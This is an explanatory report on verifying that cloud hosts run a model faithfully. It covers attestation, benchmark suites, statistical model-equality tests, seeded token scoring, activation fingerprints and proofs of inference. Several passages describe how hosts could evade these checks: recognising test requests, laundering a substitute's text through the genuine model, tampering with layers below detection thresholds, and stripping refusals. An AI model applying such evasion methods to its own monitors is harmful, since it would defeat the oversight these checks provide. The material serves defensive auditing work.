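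Client attestation has its own weaknesses. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* acknowledges that someone who modifies a device's operating system might get around App Attest, and that one such device could sign requests for many altered copies of an app. Apple therefore gives servers an approximate count of the keys each device has registered for the app in the past 30 days, so they can look for suspiciously high numbers. Websites get weaker protection because Google's check for them relies on reCAPTCHA, a bot-detection service that doesn't measure the page's code.

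GrapheneOS, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, objects to these attestation systems altogether. In a post quoted in Michael Tsai's *Attestation News* (2026), it argues that they exist to exclude hardware and software that Apple or Google hasn't approved. A developer that required attestation would turn away some people with secure phones.

AI coding tools also use client checks, mostly to enforce commercial terms. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against programs posing as its coding tool, Claude Code, and had wrongly banned some accounts while doing so. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* (2026), an engineer's reading of leaked source code, describes a code that the tool adds to its requests so Anthropic's servers can recognise the real client. Checking for copies of its own product is easier for Anthropic than judging another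 company's product.

Anthropic's App Attest service works only for apps that call its API directly. It isn't available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic often has less access to the traffic. If a host offers no attestation, a developer can still send prompts and study the answers, as any customer can.

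## Testing a host by querying it

A developer with an account on a host can test it by querying it, without the host's cooperation. The developer can send the same prompts to the host and to a copy of the model it knows to be genuine, then compare the answers. Some difference is normal, because models choose words partly at random and honest hosts run them on different hardware and software, so the hard part is deciding how much difference indicates a problem.

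### Moonshot AI's tool-call test

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes their weights and serves them through its own API. After it released Kimi K2 in 2025, users told Moonshot that the model's tool calls were less reliable on some hosts than on others. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the test it built to check this, which sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of the official API.

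The test produces two figures. The first, an F1 score, measures whether the host's model proposes tool calls at the right times. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's tool calls that the host also made. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The second, schema accuracy, is the share of proposed calls that follow the required format. An application may be unable to execute a call with a missing or misplaced field.

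The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025 for K2 Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers.

| Host | Tool calls proposed | Schema accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,958 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | 73% or more |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.9% | 73% or more |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.8% | 73% or more |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | 73% or more |
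| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 96.5% | 72.2% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% | 68.1% |

Moonshot AI set the threshold at 73 percent because its own API averaged only 76 percent in the company's repeated tests. A bad host can score only slightly lower. The official API proposed a tool call in about half of the requests, so a host that proposed one in every request, as Chutes nearly did, would still score about 66 percent.

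Chutes and NovitaAI both met the F1 threshold that day with an older version of K2, so they had probably set up the new model badly rather than cut corners on everything they hosted. Another host, Groq, formatted every call correctly with the older model but scored only 69.5 percent for timing, below the 80 percent threshold.

A low score doesn't show what caused it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer traced the fault behind one in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The Kimi K2 weights were genuine, but the model at first produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on the official API.

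The main fault was in the step that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the model's turn begins, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The second fault was that an empty message earlier in the conversation put stray symbols into the prompt. The third was that the code that reads the model's output discarded tool calls whose labels did not follow Kimi's naming scheme. Moonshot AI's own API avoided this last problem by silently correcting the labels in earlier messages.

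After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 still failed, some because the model had called tools that the application had not offered it. Moonshot AI's API prevents this with a separate component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools listed in the request. People who download the weights don't get the Enforcer. The test could detect that this guardrail was missing only because it also affects the accuracy of tool calls.

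### The 2026 test suite

After K2 Thinking came out, users began reporting odd benchmark scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings, so the company made its own API enforce the right ones. It then found a large difference between a third-party host and the official API on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. In 2026 it released a broader suite of six checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model.

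| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute check for obvious faults |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares images correctly for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers to competition mathematics, which can expose memory bugs and damage from quantization |
| Tool calls | The F1 score and format test from 2025 |
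| SWE-Bench | Programming tasks that the model carries out as an agent |

A host has to pass the first check before the others begin. Moonshot AI took about 15 hours to run the whole suite one test at a time on two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. The company publishes reference scores from its own API for comparison, such as 98.4 percent on AIME 2025. It has released the code for everything except the programming test.

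The first check costs much less to run. *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, EvalScope's documentation for its own version of the check, describes 55 tiny requests that ask the model to say "OK". Some request a forbidden temperature or another invalid setting, which a correctly configured host should reject with an error. This catches hosts that accept whatever settings the customer requests. It can't show what temperature a host uses for the requests it accepts, because the host could return the right errors and still run the model with other settings.

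None of the six checks tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests or whether the host runs a content filter. A host could fine-tune the refusals out of the model and still pass all six if the model's accuracy stayed the same. OpenAI's compatibility tests for hosts of its gpt-oss models, released in 2025, cover tool calls and the format of responses, so they don't test for refusals or content filters either.

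A developer could close part of this gap cheaply by sending a few hundred harmful and borderline requests to the host and to its own copy of the model, then comparing how often each refuses. A difference would give the developer a reason to ask the host about it, but wouldn't reveal whether the host had changed the weights or added or removed a filter.

Moonshot AI designed its suite mainly for hosts that want to run its models correctly. The company gives these hosts early access to new models so that they can test their systems before customers use them, and it works with the makers of vLLM and similar programs to fix faults in the programs themselves. It also promises a public leaderboard, which would put commercial pressure on careless hosts.

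### Serving bugs at Anthropic

Even a developer that runs its own model can miss faults in how it is served. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company attributed the problem to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

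The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. The second was a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, which corrupted the text of some answers. The third was a hidden fault in a compiler for those chips. For almost two weeks, it affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 chose its next token.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the first bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the problems right away, and the company identified them only after many users reported them.

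At the first bug's worst hour, Anthropic misrouted 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's account, puts the peak at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004 percent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A developer who sent 200 test requests to Bedrock at the peak would have had about a 70 percent chance of seeing no misrouted answers, assuming each request had an equal and independent chance of being misrouted. On Vertex AI, the developer would have needed about 250,000 requests to expect even one. Small tests therefore provide almost no evidence about rare faults, though they can rule out common ones.

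Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. In spring 2026 it received another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its products and says the API was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short.

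Anthropic's internal tests missed all three problems. Weeks of testing showed no harm from the instruction about short answers, and only a later, broader set of tests showed that it reduced quality by 3 percent. Many staff were also using different builds from the public one. The company has since said that more staff will use the public build and that it will run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt.

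All three faults were in the wrapper, so a developer testing the API would have found nothing wrong. The software firm behind the boiler chatbot could make the same kinds of changes without the developer or the host noticing, and the chatbot would probably have far fewer users to report the effects.

### Model equality testing

Benchmarks reduce thousands of answers to one score, so two models that write quite differently can get the same score. A more sensitive approach compares the answers themselves. The tester assumes that the host's answers to any prompt come from the same probability distribution as the reference copy's, and rejects this null hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

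Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this hypothesis in 2024, called model equality testing. It uses a statistic called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD). If P is the distribution of the reference copy's answers and Q is the distribution of the host's, the formula is:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are two answers from the host, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Cai and colleagues tested a version that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

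Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two host answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a host answer match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero.

Chance alone usually makes the statistic slightly different from zero. The tester therefore pools all the answers, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5 percent, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. The limit is also the share of honest hosts that the test can be expected to flag wrongly.

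The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on almost any host. It doesn't identify what has changed, because a different model, a different temperature and an added system prompt can each shift the distribution of answers.

### Quantized copies and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues examined how well such tests catch a host that wants to save money. They first trained four text classifiers to distinguish the answers of full-precision models from those of 8-bit quantized copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were 48.7 to 51.7 percent accurate, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time.

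Benchmarks were little better at distinguishing a model from its compressed copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 percent. On a difficult science test, the copy scored higher than the original. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. They usually gave the correct family name, but their answers about size or precision were reliable less than 5 percent of the time. A host can also change the name a model gives with one line in the system prompt.

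Model equality testing detected some quantized copies of larger models, but its power (the probability of detecting a real substitution) fell quickly when the host mixed genuine and substitute answers. When the host used the 8-bit copy for 20 percent of requests, power was about 5 percent, which is also how often the test should flag an honest host. With smaller models, power stayed below 20 percent even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

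A copy this hard to distinguish may be good enough for most boiler questions. But these tests measured typical answers, and a small average difference could hide a larger one on rare prompts, including those the model should refuse. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization might affect safety in unintended ways.

The same tests can also wrongly flag honest hosts. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, with the models set to always choose the most probable word. This should have removed the randomness, but the outputs never matched exactly. Cai and colleagues also point out that Gao and colleagues had found large MMD values even for a reputable host.

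Some hosts return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token in its answer. Cai and colleagues found these more informative than text because they respond to small changes in the weights. But differences in hardware and software also shift them slightly, and a host can refuse to supply them. In March 2025, Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic's API were among the services that didn't provide them.

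### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses false alarms. Honest hosts can trigger these by choosing different temperatures, penalising repeated words or adding a default system prompt, often without documenting it. Mei and colleagues therefore replace the usual null hypothesis with a composite one, that the host runs the claimed model under at least one of a range of legitimate configurations. They test this hypothesis in three steps.

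First, they run each of the host's answers through their own copy of the model to measure how surprising the copy finds it. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the copy gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of about 4.6. The score for an answer is:

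z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

The expected surprisal and standard deviation are those of text the copy itself generates, so most genuine answers should score near zero.

Second, they adjust the temperature in this calculation until the scores for the whole batch balance around zero. If an honest host uses an unusual temperature, the scores for all its answers shift together, and this step removes most of that shift. But a host that sends one request in ten to another model produces a few answers that remain surprising at any temperature.

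Third, they count the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one in 200 genuine answers would score that high. Legitimate settings can produce more, so Mei and colleagues simulated honest hosts under 16 to 19 configurations and set the limit high enough to allow for all of them. The limit was 5 to 8 answers in 200, depending on the model and type of request.

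The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host) that they had classified as honest. The hosts claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. To measure how well the method detected substitution, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated by running the claimed models on their own machines. When 10 percent of 200 answers came from a substitute, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of model equality testing, given the same allowance for honest differences, detected none of the 10 percent substitutions in the two settings the researchers compared.

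The closest substitute was the previous version of the claimed model, Qwen3.6-27B. API-TAIL detected it between 33 and 69 percent of the time in three settings, but never in the fourth, where long answers came from the model developer's own platform. The detection rate there stayed below 10 percent even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. A host that failed to upgrade some of its servers could therefore go undetected.

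The method also detects quantization poorly. On the three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights, it raised an alarm in no more than 0.3 percent of audits. It flagged some 4-bit Gemma endpoints more often, but only with long answers. A developer that forbids 4-bit copies would need other evidence to enforce the rule.

Deciding which configurations count as legitimate is partly a judgement about the market. When Mei and colleagues left word penalties out of their allowed configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of audits with short answers. It flagged one host that openly adds its own system prompt 79 percent of the time with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, even though the test allowed for a default prompt. The boiler chatbot's instructions might well have the same effect, so this test suits a host's plain API better than a finished product.

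One audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The tester needs the model's weights, which normally limits the method to open models. A developer has the weights of its closed models too, so it could use the method to check a cloud platform that hosts them. The developer could also base the allowed configurations on its contract with the platform, which would probably narrow them and make the test more sensitive.

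### The shadow API audit

Researchers have also tested shadow APIs, whose operators have a clear motive to cheat. Zhang and colleagues started by searching the code accompanying papers from two major AI conferences for unofficial API addresses. They identified 17 services that appeared in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

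Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the services in depth. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (46 percent) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than the official API did.

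To estimate error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the claimed model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of the genuine cases and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent. A developer that used model equality testing on 20 honest hosts every week would expect to wrongly flag about one a week, so it should test a flagged host again before accusing it.

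A failed fingerprint is better evidence that something has changed than of which model replaced the original. At two services, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, a much smaller gap than you would expect from a model that size. They may have been running another model, or GPT-5 with different settings. In a more convincing case, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves and found that it nearly equalled GPT-4o-mini on science questions but did far worse on mathematics.

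A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the developer's own API. All three services passed the test for Gemini-2.5-flash, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, fell from 83.82 percent on Google's API to about 37 percent on theirs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, a developer that tested only the model's identity would have missed the change in its configuration.

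The audit also tested safety behaviour, which Moonshot AI's suite does not. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised using known methods to get around refusals, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. With one disguise, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 on the official API to 0.04 on one shadow API, but with another, Gemini-2.5-flash's score fell from 0.90 to about 0.67 on all three services.

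The rise is weak evidence because both scores are close to zero, and a few answers out of 100 could account for it. The fall is much larger, but it doesn't prove that the shadow APIs were safer. Their operators might have added a filter, or a model with less reasoning might have failed to decipher the disguised requests. Either way, safety results from one endpoint, including those the developer published, may not apply to another endpoint offering the same model.

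Customers can't use price as a guide, since Zhang and colleagues found no link between a service's price and how much accuracy its models lost. Some sellers outside the audited group have started to display "model verification passed" badges. Such a badge is of little use unless the customer can find out who ran the test, when and how.

### Hosts that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the host treats test requests like any others. The filtering hosts that Bruckner describes violate this assumption by sending known test questions to the genuine model. Better statistics can't correct for this, because the answers the developer receives do come from the genuine model.

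Published tests are the easiest for a host to recognise. Moonshot AI has released half of its tool-call test, and others can run those 2,000 requests with EvalScope's *K2 verifier*. This helps honest hosts find their own mistakes. Moonshot AI can use the unpublished half to look for special treatment of the public requests, since a host that did much better on those than on the private ones would look suspicious.

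Unannounced tests work better when the prompts and accounts resemble those of ordinary customers. Repeated prompts can reveal a test, and one version of model equality testing uses ten answers to each prompt. API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt, and Mei and colleagues drew many of their prompts from real conversations. If a host gave large customers the genuine model and small ones a substitute, a developer with a large account could test it indefinitely without detecting the substitute. The developer would need several ordinary-looking accounts, perhaps opened by an independent testing firm.

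A host can change its model at any moment, so Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into normal use every day or every few thousand requests. They did not tell the services about their audit, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. A developer could reserve a contractual right to test without notice, which would discourage cheating even if the tests were infrequent.

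A developer can send test requests only where it can become a customer. It can't open an account on a classified network or a company's private servers, and it has to buy a phone to query the model inside it. Even on a public host, it can test only a sample of requests and has to infer how the model handles the rest.

A developer might avoid the recognition problem by scoring real traffic instead of sending test queries. API-TAIL can score any answer if the tester has the full prompt, so customers of the boiler chatbot's host could agree to share some of their past exchanges, which the host would have answered as ordinary traffic. If the host also recorded the random seed behind each answer, the developer could check whether its own copy of the model would have chosen the same tokens.

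## Recomputing outputs and cryptographic proofs

In a replay, the verifier runs the host's prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the model could plausibly have produced that answer. The verifier can't just rerun the prompt and require identical text, because even an honest host often can't reproduce its own answers exactly.

### Why rerunning a model gives different text

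Outputs vary even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable next token. *DiFR* reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one input 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different outputs.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

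The order in which a GPU adds numbers can change with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, because the batch size affects how the software divides up its sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the host is. The GPU doesn't vary the order at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test in which a GPU repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time.

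The outputs of mixture-of-experts models can also vary with other customers' requests. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and each sub-network can take only a limited number of tokens at once, so other requests can affect which ones a token passes through. Different GPUs and software versions add further variation.

Most of these differences are too small to change the next token. But *LLM-42* (2026), a proposal for making servers' outputs repeatable, points out that once one token differs, the rest of the text tends to diverge, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. A verifier should therefore feed the host's whole answer into its own copy of the model and check which token the copy would have chosen at each position, rather than generate a fresh answer and compare the two. The copy can process all the positions in one pass, typically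 with three to five times the throughput of generating the answer.

Software can also be written to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. A verifier with the same hardware and software as the host could then require outputs to match exactly. However, developers and hosts often use different machines, so a practical test has to allow for some differences even when the host is honest.

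### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

*DiFR*'s main method, Token-DiFR, removes most of the deliberate randomness. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. Many serving programs, including vLLM, add random noise to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which always produces the same numbers when it starts from the same seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can recreate the noise.

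The verifier then calculates a score for the token that the host returned:

score = highest value of (logit + temperature × noise) − value of (logit + temperature × noise) for the returned token

Here is an example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the host returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
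| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

The verifier expects token 2. If the host returned token 1, its score of 0.3 might be due to rounding. Rounding is much less likely to explain token 3, which has a score of 2.5. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks these tokens about 56, 34 and 9 percent of the time, so none of them would look suspicious.

Someone other than the host should choose the seeds, because a host that chose its own could try one after another until it got an answer it preferred.

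### What Token-DiFR detects

A single token's score is weak evidence, so the verifier caps each score, averages the capped scores over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from honest runs. The cap keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average.

*DiFR* tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. The paper measured detection by AUC, counting only thresholds with few false alarms. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of honest and faulty batches. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about a page of text. By contrast, API-TAIL, which works without seeds, almost never detected 4-bit copies of Qwen.

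Subtler faults take more tokens to detect. A model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a host can save memory by storing this cache at 8-bit precision. Detecting this reduced precision took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. More than 95 percent of the tokens can still match when faults are this small.

The researchers also tried a simple way to evade detection. They adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its answers were, on average, exactly as surprising as the genuine model's. A detector based on average surprise then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

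Detection can weaken when the verifier and the host use different GPUs. With the two 8-billion-parameter models, mixing honest runs from NVIDIA's A100 and H200 chips made almost no difference. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the honest runs varied so much that a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 could no longer be detected from the average score. On matching machines, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Giving more weight to rare, large scores also helped.

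The serving software also affects the scores. When the researchers ran the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software, its scores were about as far off as those from the 8-bit cache. They left those runs out of their main comparison. A developer would have to decide whether to accept a host that uses such software or ask it to switch.

The verifier also has to copy the host's method of drawing random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running models. If Ollama's filters leave only one possible token, it picks that token without drawing a random number. If the verifier's software draws one anyway, its random numbers won't match Ollama's for the rest of the answer. Many hosts also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. *DiFR* proposes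 a way to verify outputs generated like this but doesn't test it.

At temperature zero, sampling adds no random noise, so anyone with the weights can check a host without knowing the seeds. Customers of open models can already do this, and it should catch honest mistakes such as a misconfigured prompt format. But a dishonest host could evade this check by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

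*DiFR* recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for routine checks. If the boiler chatbot's answers averaged 200 tokens, a batch would contain 25 to 50 of them. The developer would learn whether the host was generally running the model properly, but averaging could hide a small change to one answer.

### Activation fingerprints

A host can provide more evidence per token by recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while generating each token. Storing all of them would take too much space, so researchers have developed short fingerprints of the activations.

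In Activation-DiFR, the host and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same compression matrix, which reduces the thousands of activations at one position to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distance between different sets of activations. The host saves these numbers with its answer. The verifier runs the answer through its own copy of the model, compresses the activations the same way and measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. This method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It doesn't need the seed used for choosing tokens, but the host has to modify its serving software.

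*TOPLOC* uses a different fingerprint that records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, taking less than a thousandth of the space of the full activations. In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. *DiFR* disputes this result for small changes and attributes the problem to *TOPLOC*'s use of one threshold for all models. When *DiFR* fitted a threshold to each model, *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints also detected 4-bit quantization within a few tokens, which suggests the single threshold was the main problem. Activation-DiFR still needed less data for the same accuracy.

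Neither fingerprint shows that the genuine model wrote the text. A host could have a cheaper model or a person write the boiler chatbot's answer, then run the finished text through the genuine model to get the activations. The fingerprint would match perfectly because it records how the genuine model processes a text, regardless of who or what wrote it.

*DiFR* argues that a host would save nothing by writing answers with a cheap substitute and then having the genuine model read them, since it would still have to run the genuine model. Its own figures make this doubtful. If reading a finished answer has three to five times the throughput of writing one, a host with a very cheap substitute could still cut its costs by more than half. *FlashProve-Next* calls this "laundering". Checking the tokens against a shared seed would expose it, because the substitute would often choose different tokens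 from the genuine model. *DiFR* recommends combining both methods where the stakes are high.

Fingerprints from a single layer may also miss deliberate tampering inside the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes small changes to a model's layers that stay within *TOPLOC*'s tolerance but gradually lead to a different answer, such as one that reverses a statement about safety. *TOPLOC* is better at detecting cruder attacks, such as a hidden system prompt to always praise tacos.

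### Replaying a closed model

Customers can't recompute a closed model's outputs because they don't have the weights. The developer has them, so it is well placed to check the companies that host its model. A small random sample of outputs should be enough to reveal that a host has loaded the wrong weights or settings, because this will affect many answers.

The hard part is getting the records. The developer needs the complete prompt as the model received it, including the system prompt and the retrieved pages of the boiler manual, with any cuts a router made. It also needs the sampling settings, the seed and the exact tokens of the answer. If the software firm kept only the customers' questions, a replay would make genuine answers look wrong. On Amazon Bedrock or a classified network, the developer can't read the prompts at all, so replay depends on who holds the logs and what they will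 share.

One way around this would be to run the replay program in a TEE on the host's side, where it could read the prompts and send the developer only the scores. The developer would have to trust the hardware, but the program would need to process only a sample of the traffic.

### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that an answer *y* equals *F(W, x, r)*, where *W* is the model's weights, *x* is the prompt, *r* is the random seed and *F* is the exact procedure for running the model. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, and each proof shows that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. The weights and activations stay secret, but the verifier needs the prompt and the answer.

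To make a proof, the prover records the numbers that the model computes along the way, commits to that record, and shows that the numbers satisfy the equations that define the model. The verifier checks random combinations of these equations instead of repeating the whole computation, because a false number is very likely to make the check fail.

A simple version of this idea works for matrix multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random vector v, multiplies B by v, then A by the result, and compares that with C times v. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail the check. In practice, the random choices come from hashing the prover's commitments, so the prover can't choose them and the verifier doesn't have to be online.

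These proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary models round their calculations. Most systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the most probable token differed between Qwen2.5-32B and a whole-number version of it at 13.7 percent of positions. On general knowledge and arithmetic tests, whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

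The host has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof will cover a different answer from the one they received. *Sable* does avoid the difficulty outsiders have recreating quantized copies, because a fixed program converts the original weights and anyone can recompute the commitment for an open model. A developer could publish the correct commitment alongside its signed release.

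### What proofs cost

Until recently, proofs of inference were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run through the network). *DiFR* also repeats *TOPLOC*'s estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, when one pass can cover a finished answer. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

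In November, Anthropic released an open-source prototype called FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds on one NVIDIA H100.

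*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from the same month. The proof sizes are for 1,024 tokens with FlashProve and 4,096 with Sable.

| System | Model tested | Proving time compared with running the model | Proof size | Time to check | Designed to hide weights |
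|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| *FlashProve-Next* | 0.6 billion parameters | About 103 times | 8 MiB | 11 seconds | Yes |

Each ratio compares proving with a different way of running the model, so the ratios can't be used to rank the systems. FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style setup on eight GPUs, while Sable's is its own software, which runs the model in whole numbers. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

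With this much overhead, a host could prove a sample of its answers but not all of them. Proving one answer in 100 at FlashProve's ratios would add 72 to 94 percent to the host's computation. The host would have to commit to all its answers before it learned which ones it must prove.

### What the proofs leave out

Constantin writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Solberg, who built a competing system, describes the proofs more narrowly. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable one after a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most probable choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so it can't confirm that a host used the agreed temperature and seed.

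Sable covers more of the answer, including every token, the sampling and the point at which the model stops. But its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models for now.

*FlashProve-Next* lets the host keep its normal software and rounding. It proves a random selection of the computation and allows small errors. But with the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take about 6.6 times as much proving.

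The proof systems themselves may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's collaborators verified FlashProve's protocol with the proof assistant Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. A person still has to compare them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs much less computation than zkLLM. The host commits to all the activations but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier's check takes 12.4. The method is faster because it replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how easily activations can be told apart. It may be enough to discourage a host from cutting corners, but it gives weaker assurance against someone who designs an attack around the test.

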